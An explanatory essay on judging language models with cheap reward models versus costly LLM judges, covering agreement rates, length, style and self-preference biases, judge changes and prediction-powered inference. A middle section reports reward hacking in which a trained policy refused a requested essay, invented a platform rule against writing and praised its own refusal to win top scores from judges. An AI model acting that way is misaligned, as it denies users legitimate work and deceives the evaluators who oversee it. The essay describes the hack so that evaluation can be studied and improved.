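Much of the recent evidence comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between responses from two unnamed models. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, had GPT-5.2 judge 39,716 of these comparisons, excluding ties. It agreed with the human vote 68.3% of the time. If its mistakes were balanced, 128 of its verdicts would be worth about 17 error-free ones.

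GPT-5.2's mistakes were not balanced for GPT-4-1106-Preview, the model that Xu and Sun studied most closely. People preferred that model in 76.0% of its 5,360 comparisons, and GPT-5.2 agreed with their votes 72.05% of the time. A judge that always chose GPT-4-1106-Preview would have agreed with them 76% of the time. The correlation between GPT-5.2's verdicts and the votes was only 0.18. These figures imply that GPT-5.2 gave the model a win rate of about 81%, and sided with it in about two-thirds of the comparisons where people preferred the other response. Balanced mistakes at the same accuracy would have lowered the win rate to 61%, so the dilution formula would have been wrong about both the size and the direction of the error.

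Agreement is higher on MT-Bench, where experts supplied the labels. Norman and colleagues found that their 21 judges agreed with those labels between 79% and 85% of the time. They also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so part of the drop probably comes from ties, which the raw agreement rate leaves out.

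Reward models can do at least as well as LLM judges. Arena trained one on millions of its own votes and reports that it predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models. But Arena is assessing its own product, and a model trained on Arena votes has an advantage in predicting them. The same lead may not hold on other kinds of prompts.

An older comparison also found the two types of judge fairly close. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on pairs of responses by the same model, one correct and one incorrect, from five benchmarks. Several reward models with about 8 billion parameters picked the correct response 61% to 64% of the time. Claude 3.5 picked it 68% of the time with the judging prompt from Arena-Hard and 59% with the one from AlpacaEval. If mistakes were balanced, 1,000 verdicts from those small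 reward models would be worth 48 to 78 error-free ones, and 128 from Claude with the better prompt would be worth 17. But accuracy varied by task, and one 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 44% on coding problems, worse than guessing.

### A higher price doesn't guarantee closer agreement

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared five current LLM judges with human votes on 4,000 Arena comparisons. Two low-cost judges, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, had kappas of 0.30 and 0.27, but a third, GPT-6 Luna, had 0.05. The larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had 0.22 and 0.20. All five scores are somewhat low because the study excluded tied human votes but let the judges declare ties, which always counted as disagreements. Han and Kim point out that closer agreement with Arena voters doesn't make a judge's verdicts more correct.

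They also tested how many verdicts each judge needed to find the model that people preferred. They took 23 pairs of models where the human win rate was at least ten percentage points from 50%, and repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 comparisons. A judge passed at a given size if at least 95% of its samples gave the same winner as the full set of human votes.

| Source of verdicts | Pairs passed with 25 | Pairs passed with 50 or 100 | Pairs never passed |
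|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 4 | 16 |

Where a judge never passed, its win rate was either on the wrong side of 50% or too close to 50% for samples of this size. More verdicts might fix the second problem but not the first. Nine models are too few to establish a general ranking of judges, but the results are a good reason not to treat price as a measure of quality.

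Haiku and Flash-Lite often needed fewer verdicts than people did. A single vote is a noisy measure of what people in general prefer. If 70% of people prefer one response on every prompt, a judge that always picks the majority's favourite will match a randomly chosen voter only 70% of the time, even though its verdicts show the popular choice more reliably than individual votes do. An effective sample size based on agreement with single votes is therefore too low for such a judge, though the judge's win rate will exaggerate how strongly people prefer the winner.

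### Length, style and family

Bias often comes from features that judges reward more than people do. Length is the best-known example, and according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), both reward models and LLM judges favour longer responses.

A fairly mild preference is enough to reach the break-even point. Suppose a judge picks the longer response on 20% of prompts regardless of quality, and judges the rest fairly. If two models are equally good but A writes the longer response 70% of the time, A's win rate will be

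0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%

If A writes the longer response 90% of the time, its win rate will be 58%.

Newer LLM judges may have less of this problem. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They used a single set of judging instructions, so the result may not hold for other instructions. Soumik found that length preferences differed between model families, and that style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 on the study's measure before any correction.

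*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) showed how strongly a judge can prefer style. They rewrote one model's responses in several ways and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing an important fact in each response lowered the model's score by 13%, making the responses concise lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. Penalising brevity almost five times as heavily as a factual error is hard to defend, though most people would probably mind the sarcasm too. GPT-4o mini is now old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current judges.

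Costly judges are biased too, in favor of responses from themselves or related models. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether models anticipate what users need, shows how much this may matter. On one part of the test, GPT-5.5 led the second-best model by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge, by 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and by 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 came first with all three judges. These are weighted scores rather than win rates, but its lead shrank by 17 to 20 points with the other two judges, which is far more than the sampling error of even 128 examples.

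Better judging instructions remove only part of a judge's self-preference bias. Yang et al. (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, reduced it by an average of 31.5% by having the judge assess several aspects of a response separately.

### Judging a model with the reward model that trained it

The bias is likely to be largest when the cheap judge is the reward model used in training. Reinforcement learning changes a model (called the policy in this setting) so that its responses score higher. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

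judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Training raises the total, and it can do this by raising either of the first two parts. In these terms, reward hacking is a rise in the average bias during training. Before training, the reward model might favour a few responses that happen to be long or flattering. Afterwards, the policy may produce such responses on nearly every prompt, because training rewarded them.

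An agreement rate measured on ordinary responses is therefore weak evidence of how the judge will handle responses from a model trained to get high scores from it. Liu, Yu and colleagues demonstrated this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They treated a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge and had it score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Of the models that gave a score without reasoning first, the largest had 14 billion parameters and agreed very well with the gold standard, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) of 0.88.

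Next they used the small judges as reward models to train three policies, and tested them on 1,000 held-out prompts. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that had trained them, but their scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then fell sharply. This happened with non-reasoning judges of every size, though later with larger ones. A researcher who relied on the training judge would have seen an almost perfect score on 1,000 examples, with a very narrow confidence interval, while the policy was getting worse by the gold standard.

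Training against a judge can produce real gains. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), policies trained on a reward that included experts' criteria also improved according to two judges from other model families that never saw those criteria. The gains were only about one point, and the two judges disagreed on about 12% of items, but both ranked every policy trained on the criteria above its counterpart trained without them.

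### A policy that fooled judges it never trained against

In the non-reasoning cases, a costly judge revealed that the gains weren't real. Liu and colleagues also trained policies with small judges that reasoned before scoring, and in those cases the gold-standard judge failed too. Its scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly.

Reading the responses showed that one policy had learned to trick the gold-standard judge. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused and claimed that the platform's rules forbade writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The judge accepted the invented rule and gave the response 9 out of 9. The policy used this strategy consistently in more than 100 inspected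 responses. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against the trick didn't stop it from working.

This success came partly from training the small reasoning judges on the gold standard's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without it, the resulting policies fooled only the judge they had trained against.

That explanation doesn't cover the results on Arena-Hard v2.0. Its judge, GPT-4.1, had played no part in the training, and the benchmark used different prompts and compared responses in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. The policy, based on the small Llama 3.1 8B, still beat the reference model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time on creative writing, just behind OpenAI's o3 and ahead of Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39% on hard prompts. But another policy, trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 91% on creative writing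 and 86% on hard prompts.

This result has limits. Policies built from two other base models did not do as well on Arena-Hard, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer judges might recognise the trick. But the experiment shows that a judge can be expensive, independent of the training and still badly wrong. If GPT-4.1 had judged 128 creative-writing prompts and the policy had won 115, the Wilson interval would have run from 83% to 94%. A larger sample or repeated verdicts would not have exposed the problem.

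Reading a few responses would have quickly exposed it, since a refusal to write an essay is easy to spot. Any researcher who reports a win rate for a model trained against a judge should read some responses, especially when a small model suddenly rivals much larger ones. Liu and colleagues warn against relying on a single judge or benchmark. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter test, crediting a response with meeting a criterion only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree that it does. It treats even this panel as a stronger reference rather than as the truth.

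### Where the cheap judge is better

A cheap judge that played no part in training has advantages for tracking a model's progress. A reward model with fixed weights gives the same response the same score each time, apart from small rounding differences, so random judge noise adds almost nothing to the error. It also stays available in its original form, whereas a commercial provider may withdraw or update a model halfway through a project.

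Some cheap LLM judges are also very repeatable. When Han and Kim had models judge 500 comparisons three times each, Flash-Lite gave the same result all three times on every comparison, and Opus 5.5 did so on 87%. But a repeatable judge can still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts very consistently but had the strongest position biases of the 21 judges. A reward model that scores responses separately at least has no position bias.

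Separate scoring also lets researchers compare checkpoints with almost no extra compute. Once the reward model has scored 1,000 responses from each of 50 checkpoints, the researcher can calculate a head-to-head win rate for any of the 1,225 pairs without more scoring. An LLM judge that compares responses in pairs would need new calls for each pair of checkpoints.

If the cheap judge agrees with the costly judge 80% of the time and its mistakes are balanced, 1,000 cheap verdicts can detect a true head-to-head win rate as low as about 57.4% with 80% power, compared with 62.3% for 128 costly verdicts. That extra sensitivity matters when successive checkpoints differ by only a few points.

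Bias is also less of a problem when the researcher only wants to know whether a model is improving. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge with a fixed bias shifts the whole curve by a constant. If a judge overrates every checkpoint by eight points, a rise from 58% to 63% against the same reference is still a real gain of five points. The 4.1-point limit then applies to the change in bias between checkpoints, not its overall size, if the two checkpoints' verdicts have a correlation of about 0.5.

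However, the bias may change during training. In the earlier example of a judge that picks the longer response on 20% of prompts, a policy whose responses are longer than the reference half the time at first and 90% of the time by the end will gain eight points without improving. Plotting response length beside the win rate would reveal this drift, but only if the researcher thinks to check length. *Rubric Dropout* checks more generally by scoring the policy every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's level off or fall, the policy is probably learning to raise the training judge's scores without getting better.

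## Can win rates from different judges or samples be compared?

Suppose a paper tests two training methods against the same reference responses and prints this table.

| Method | Judge | Examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Costly LLM judge | 128 | 58% |
| B | Reward model | 1,000 | 54% |

A looks four points better. If the two samples are independent, the variances of the win rates add, and the standard error of the gap is

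√(0.58 × 0.42/128 + 0.54 × 0.46/1,000) = 4.6 points

The 95% margin is 9.1 points, so the results fit anything from a 5-point lead for B to a 13-point lead for A. Almost nine-tenths of the variance comes from the 128 examples, so even unlimited reward-model verdicts would only reduce the margin to 8.6 points.

A more precise gap wouldn't settle the matter, because the two rows differ in judge as well as method. The gap is the sum of two differences:

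(A − B, both with the costly judge) + (costly judge − reward model, both on B)

The gap between the two win rates can come from the training methods or from the judges. If the costly judge would also have given B 58%, the methods are equal and the whole gap comes from the judges. Gaps this large between judges are easy to find. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation test, for example, the win rates from people and GPT-4 differed by 11 points on one model.

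### The judge and its version

Ayyagari's four judges ranked the same ten models from the same stored responses, which shows how much a change of judge can matter. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. Ten models make 45 pairs.

| Judges | Tau, Arena-Hard | Pairs in opposite order | Tau, AlpacaEval 2 |
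|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 8 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 13 | not completed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 10 | not completed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 5 | not completed |

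Judge noise explains only part of the disagreement, since two runs of the same judge on Arena-Hard had an average tau between 0.90 and 0.98. The lowest tau values need some caution because, with ten models, 0.42 isn't significantly different from zero. A length limit also cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard responses, and the judges may have treated unfinished responses differently.

Using the same brand of judge isn't enough to make win rates comparable. The two versions of Sonnet disagreed with each other on more pairs than Gemini and Haiku did, even though Gemini and Haiku come from different companies. An upgraded model isn't necessarily a better judge either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested successive upgrades within two model families. Only the step from the 1.7-billion to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave a robust gain, and no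 step between successive MiniMax releases did.

Ayyagari also tested 15 orderings of models that seemed likely to hold, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. These came mostly from vendors' product tiers, model generations and public leaderboards, not from published results on the same benchmarks. Twelve held in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run with every judge used to test them.

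The second test is stricter partly because it includes more runs. One of the four extra failures came from a single Sonnet 4.5 run that differed from the others. The other three reflect real disagreement between judges. For example, Gemini ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Opus 4.1 on Arena-Hard, while both Sonnet judges ranked Opus 4.1 higher. Gemini was also the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, possibly because of self-preference or the unfinished responses. If an ordering only has to hold in most runs, 13 orderings pass with Gemini and ten pass with every judge.

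Changing the judge can shift scores even when it barely changes the ranking. Average MT-Bench scores for the same responses ranged from 7.64 out of 10 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge to 9.58 with Gemini. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a test of personalised multimodal models, replaced GPT-5.4 mini with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge of 11 models. Most scores fell, but the two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.91 on one measure and 0.66 on another. A model's rank among others tested with the same judge is therefore safer to compare across papers than its win rate. Even ranks can change a lot on some tasks, though, and *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that changing the judge often reordered the models on marketing ideas.

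A gap between two judges' win rates doesn't show which judge is wrong, so it isn't safe to treat one as the standard and adjust the other to match. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found strong biases in both reward models and LLM judges. Soumik warns that a length-bias correction that works for one provider's judge may not work for another's.

### The judging instructions

Two papers can use the same judge but word its instructions differently. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, gave GPT-4o mini 100 versions of its instructions on AlpacaEval 2. The ranking of four similar models changed in 36% of the versions. Some wordings raised or lowered the scores of all the models. That shift largely cancels if the judge uses the same wording for both models being compared, but otherwise it changes the measured difference between them.

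Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated the effect of wording from ordinary judge noise. They had 25 judges assess each item four times, twice with one set of instructions and twice with a reworded set, and calculated

cost of rewording = agreement on identical wording − agreement across wordings

The analysis excluded results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, because a noisy judge's agreement has little room to fall further.

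| Task | Average cost of rewording (points) |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choosing the preferred response | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | 3.4 |

The preference task, which used 130 pairs of MT-Bench responses, is the closest to a win rate. If a judge is otherwise perfectly consistent, a 4.5-point loss means the new wording flips about six verdicts in 128. The win rate moves by about 4.5 points if all six flips favour the same model, and typically by about 1.9 points if each favours either model at random.

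Judges differ widely around this average. On the preference task, the loss from rewording was 0.4 points for Gemma 4 31B and 13.1 for Llama 4 Scout. When Bellibatlu and colleagues treated judges from the same company as related evidence, they could not quite establish that the average loss for preferences exceeds two points, their threshold for a meaningful effect. No independent person or model checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing, so a few of the changes may be reasonable responses to a different question.

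Ratings need closer matching than choices between two responses do. Collapsing the five-point coherence scale to "high" and "low" removed about three-fifths of the effect of a mismatch, because five points give a judge more ways to change its answer slightly.

### Ties and response order

Suppose the costly judge's 58% comes from 63 wins, 22 ties and 43 losses, counting each tie as half a win. The same verdicts give 59.4% if the researcher drops the ties, and 66.4% as a win-tie rate, which counts ties as wins. A reward model would pick a winner on nearly all of those 22 prompts. If its verdicts matched the costly judge's on the other prompts, its win rate could be anywhere from 49.2% to 66.4%, depending on how it broke the ties.

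Some leaderboards also adjust win rates for response length, and an adjusted win rate can't be compared with a raw one. On AlpacaEval 2, all three of Ayyagari's judges preferred Qwen3-235B to Claude Opus 4.5, whose responses were 43% shorter. On prompts where each model's response was about as long as the reference, two of the judges, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5, preferred Opus.

A difference in response order can affect the comparison just as much. The position-biased judge in the earlier example gave a model a win rate of 60% or 40% against an equally good one, depending on the order. A fair reward model would give 50%, ten points away from either figure. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because it put the correct response first in every pair, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect.

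A correction for answer order measured on one set of prompts may not suit another. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges on MT-Bench and the harder JudgeBench. Three judges changed their verdicts after the answers were swapped at least 2.4 times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often on JudgeBench.

### The reference response

A stronger reference lowers every win rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats the old reference 58% of the time and the new reference beats the old one 60% of the time, A beats the new reference 48% of the time.

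*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) lists scores against three reference models on WildBench, a set of 1,024 prompts from real users. Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means the model did as well as the reference.

| Model | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −1.3 | 39.1 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | −4.3 | 37.8 | 51.3 |
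| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −4.4 | 40.9 | 50.2 |

Each of these three models ranks first in one column. The gaps within a column are at most 3.4 points, so chance could have produced the changes in ranking. It could not have produced the jump of 40 points or more from the first column to the others.

Small gaps in win rate are doubtful even when the judge, prompts and reference all match. Xu and colleagues compared the length-adjusted AlpacaEval ranking with human votes from Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation (tau) was 0.87 across all pairs of models but 0.20 for pairs less than two points apart, so the two rankings ordered only about 60% of those close pairs the same way. Some of that disagreement must come from the human ranking, which is also uncertain for similar models.

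### Separate samples and fixed subsets

Suppose two papers match on everything except the prompts, because each drew its own 128 from the same large collection. One paper may have drawn an easier set by chance, and without paired verdicts that difference still affects the gap between their win rates. The margin on the gap is 12.2 points, compared with 8.7 if the verdicts were paired and had a correlation of 0.5.

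If the papers drew their prompts from different collections, the gap between their win rates also includes any effect of that difference, which a larger sample won't remove. Agreement between judges also depends on the prompts. The tau between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 was 0.64 on Arena-Hard and 0.96 on AlpacaEval 2. In Norman and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges for agreement with the labels on MT-Bench but 19th on JudgeBench.

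A fixed, published subset avoids the problem. If every paper uses the same 128 prompts and reference responses and releases the judge's verdict on each prompt, readers can pair the results by prompt. A later paper can then compare against an earlier model without running it again.

The drawback is that researchers will tune their models to the subset, even if they don't train on it. Suppose 20 teams each try ten equally good variants, and the best of the 200 tops the leaderboard. If the verdicts on any two variants have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's win rate will be about 8.6 points too high on average. The subset also has its own sampling error, which affects every paper that uses it. If it is a random 128 examples from a collection of 1,000, a model's win rate on it can be eight points away from its win rate on the whole collection.

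One safeguard is to use the published subset for development and draw a new random set for each round of final results. Every model in a round, including older ones, then needs judging on the new prompts. That costs $1.54 per model at the earlier price of $0.012 per verdict, plus the cost of generating the responses.

### Settings for the judge and the models

Two win rates are comparable only if the judge used the same temperature for both. Lowering the temperature, like taking a majority vote, can inflate the win rate of a model that the judge only slightly prefers.

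The software used to run the judge can also affect its verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through direct calls and through an agent harness, a program that sent it items in batches of 50 and offered no control over temperature. On the preference task, the judge's agreement with itself was 96.5% with direct calls and 88.1% with the harness.

A limit on output length can cut off a judge's answer before it reaches a verdict. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini's free-text judgements had no readable verdict, often because the text ran past the limit. A fixed answer format removed nearly all of these failures. If a judge fails this often and the model's win rate on the remaining prompts is 58%, dropping the failures leaves it at 58%, counting them as ties gives 56%, and counting them as losses gives 44%. Dropping them is safe only if failures are as likely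 on prompts the model would have won as on prompts it would have lost.

The models under test also need the same settings. A low limit on response length penalises a model that writes long answers, because the judge sees them unfinished.

### Running both judges on the same 128 examples

Filling in the missing results makes the original table much more useful. The costly judge assesses B on the same 128 prompts it used for A, and the reward model scores both methods on all 1,000 prompts, including those 128. Suppose the results are as follows, with no ties.

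| Method | Costly judge, 128 | Reward model, same 128 | Reward model, other 872 | Reward model, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57.8% | 51.6% | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| B | 60.2% | 54.7% | 53.9% | 54.0% |

B is now ahead with both judges. A led by four points in the original table only because the costly judge gives both methods higher win rates than the reward model does.

With a correlation of 0.5 between the two methods' verdicts, B's lead is still not statistically significant with either judge. It is 2.3 ± 8.7 points with the costly judge and 2.9 ± 3.1 points with the reward model on all 1,000 prompts.

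The next step is to compare the judges prompt by prompt. For method A, the verdicts might be:

| | Reward model: win | Reward model: loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly judge: win | 57 | 17 | 74 |
| Costly judge: loss | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| Total | 66 | 62 | 128 |

The judges agree on 102 of the 128 prompts, or 80%. The gap between their win rates depends only on the other 26:

gap = (17 − 9)/128 = 6.3 points

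standard error = √(17 + 9 − (17 − 9)²/128) / 128 = 3.9 points

The 95% interval for the gap runs from −1.5 to 14 points, so the judges may differ a lot or hardly at all. The researcher should make the same table for B. B's gap here is 5.5 points, close to A's, but both estimates are too noisy to show that the true gaps are equal. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract six points from each of the costly judge's win rates to put them on the reward model's scale.

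On their own, the other 872 verdicts support claims only about the reward model, such as that it picks B more often or that its choices vary by category. However narrow the interval becomes, they can't show that the costly judge would agree.

The reward model's win rates can be used to check the sample. If the 128 prompts are a random draw from the 1,000, the reward model's win rate on them should be within about nine points of its win rate on the rest. A larger gap suggests that the 128 are unusual, perhaps because someone took the first 128 in a file sorted by topic.

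### What a results table should report

Readers can make these comparisons only if the paper gives enough detail. Beside each win rate, or in a note below the table, it should report:

- the exact version of the judge or reward model, and the dates of any paid calls
- the full judging instructions, the response order, and the judge's temperature, reasoning budget and output limit
- the reference model, and the generation settings for every model
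- the prompt identifiers and how the researchers chose them
- the numbers of wins, ties, losses and unreadable verdicts
- the confidence interval and the kinds of randomness it covers

Fiedler recommends the last item because an interval may account for variation in the choice of prompts, in repeated judge runs, in both or in neither. Researchers should also report whether they corrected the win rate for judge errors.

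A file with each model's verdict on each prompt is more useful than any of these summaries, and Ayyagari recommends publishing one that includes every repeated run. Readers can use it to pair two models' results, apply their own rule for ties and find the prompts on which two judges disagree. Verdicts for 50 checkpoints on 1,000 prompts make only 50,000 entries, so the file is small enough to publish.

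Ayyagari also advises using at least two judges from different families, or naming the judge in the claim and warning that another judge might give a different result. "A beats the reference on 58% of prompts according to Claude Sonnet 4.6" is a narrower claim than the same sentence without the judge's name. If a paper uses two judges, each should have its own column, left blank for any method it didn't judge.

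## Can the two samples be combined into one better estimate?

A researcher can combine the two judges' win rates once both have assessed the same 128 examples. The reward model's win rate on 1,000 examples has little sampling error but an unknown bias relative to the costly judge, and the 128 shared examples give an estimate of that bias. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this estimate to correct the reward model's win rate.

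### Correcting the cheap win rate

The method has four steps:

1. Score all 1,000 examples with the reward model.
2. Draw 128 of them at random and have the costly judge assess those too.
3. On the 128, subtract the reward model's win rate from the costly judge's.
4. Add that gap to the reward model's win rate on all 1,000.

In the earlier example, method A had a win rate of 57.81% with the costly judge on the 128 examples. With the reward model it had 51.56% on the same 128 and 51.10% on all 1,000. The corrected win rate is

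51.10% + (57.81% − 51.56%) = 57.35%

Putting the terms in a different order helps to explain why this works:

57.81% + (51.10% − 51.56%) = 57.35%

The reward model gave A a slightly higher win rate on the 128 prompts than on the full 1,000, which suggests that the 128 favored A by chance. To correct for this, the method lowers the costly judge's win rate a little. A constant bias in the reward model wouldn't change the correction, because overrating A by 20 points on both samples would raise both of the reward model's win rates equally.

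*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this design, where the costly labels cover a random part of the full set. Other papers average the cheap verdicts over only the unlabelled examples, which would change A's estimate by less than a tenth of a point.

### Tuning the weight

The two judges disagree on a fifth of the prompts, so a sample that looks lucky to the reward model may not be as lucky with the costly judge. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

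estimate = costly win rate on the 128 + λ × (cheap win rate on all 1,000 − cheap win rate on the 128)

A weight of 0 ignores the reward model, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen independently of the costly labels. The choice affects only the precision, which is best when

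λ = covariance of the two judges' verdicts / variance of the cheap verdicts

With only wins and losses, λ is A's win rate under the costly judge on prompts where the reward model picks A, minus the same win rate on prompts where the reward model picks the reference. A wins 57 out of 66 in the first group and 17 out of 62 in the second, so λ = 0.86 − 0.27 = 0.59.

| Estimate for method A | Win rate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
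|---|---|---|---|
| 128 costly verdicts alone | 57.8% | 4.4 | 49.3% to 66.4% |
| PPI (weight 1) | 57.4% | 4.0 | 49.5% to 65.2% |
| PPI++ (weight 0.59) | 57.5% | 3.6 | 50.4% to 64.6% |

The estimate hardly changes, but with PPI++ the interval is about a sixth narrower and now barely excludes 50%. A researcher who tried all three methods and reported only the one that reached significance would mislead readers.

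### What the cheap verdicts are worth

With the best weight, the variance of the combined estimate is

(s²/n) × (1 − r²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of costly verdicts, N is the total number of examples, s² is the variance of a costly verdict and r is the correlation between the two judges' verdicts. The first factor is the variance of the estimate from the costly verdicts alone. The second factor is the share of that variance that remains after the correction. Dividing n by that share gives the number of costly verdicts that would be equally precise on their own.

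For win rates near 50% and balanced mistakes, r is twice the agreement rate minus one, so 80% agreement gives r = 0.6.

| Agreement between judges | r | Costly verdicts that 128 plus 1,000 cheap ones are worth | Standard error (points) | Same, with unlimited cheap verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 164 | 3.9 | 171 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 187 | 3.7 | 200 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 223 | 3.3 | 251 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 290 | 2.9 | 356 |
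| 95% | 0.9 | 436 | 2.4 | 674 |

At 80% agreement, the 1,000 cheap verdicts improve the estimate about as much as 59 extra costly ones would. With them, the smallest head-to-head win rate that the test can detect with 80% power falls from 62.3% to about 60.2%. The reward model's 1,000 verdicts alone would be enough to detect 57.4%, but only if its mistakes were balanced. PPI++ loses much of that sensitivity because it doesn't assume balanced mistakes and has to estimate the bias from 128 examples.

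Collecting more cheap verdicts does little to recover it. Even an unlimited supply would raise 187 to only 200, as the last column shows. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, for win-or-lose verdicts, no other unbiased method using only the two judges' verdicts can do better. The gain over the costly sample alone therefore cannot exceed a factor of 1/(1 − r²).

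A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a high correlation, particularly when one model nearly always wins. Suppose the costly judge prefers A to a weak reference on 90% of prompts, and the cheap judge picks A on a random 90%. The judges agree 82% of the time and both give A a 90% win rate, but r is zero, so the cheap verdicts add nothing. A weak correlation helps only slightly. At r = 0.2, 128 costly verdicts and 1,000 cheap ones are worth about 133 costly ones. Xu and Sun note that the gains from PPI++ are often small or negligible in practice.

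If the target is the win rate on these particular 1,000 prompts, the variance becomes (s²/n)(1 − n/N)(1 − r²), and at r = 0.6 the standard error is 3.3 points instead of 3.7.

### Using more than wins and losses

A reward model's win or loss doesn't show how far apart the two scores were. A researcher can use the score gap as the cheap signal instead, since the method only needs a number for each example. Dorner and colleagues tried something similar on MMLU, using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to a model's answer instead of a right-or-wrong verdict. This gave a more precise estimate from the same number of costly labels for every model tested.

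However, the costly judge's preference may not change in a straight line with the size of the gap. A lead of 6 points may mean little more than a lead of 3. Chen and colleagues simulated cheap ratings with three levels and a curved relationship to the true score. PPI, PPI++ and more flexible methods all gave intervals with the right coverage, but the flexible ones, such as estimating a separate average for each level, gave the narrowest. Xu and Sun describe an extreme case where the cheap score is high at both ends of the true scale and low in the middle. The overall correlation is zero, so PPI++ gains nothing from the cheap score, although that score is informative within each half of the scale.

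Zhang and colleagues allow several cheap signals at once, each with its own weight. They also advise estimating the gap between two models directly. In the earlier example, method B led A by 2.3 points with the costly judge. With the reward model, B led by 3.1 points on the same 128 prompts and by 2.9 on all 1,000. The researcher subtracts A's score from B's on each prompt, separately for each judge, and applies the PPI++ formula to those differences. If the two judges' differences have a correlation of 0.6, the estimate of B's lead becomes about 2.2 points and its margin of error shrinks from 8.7 points to 7.2.

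### How many verdicts of each kind to buy

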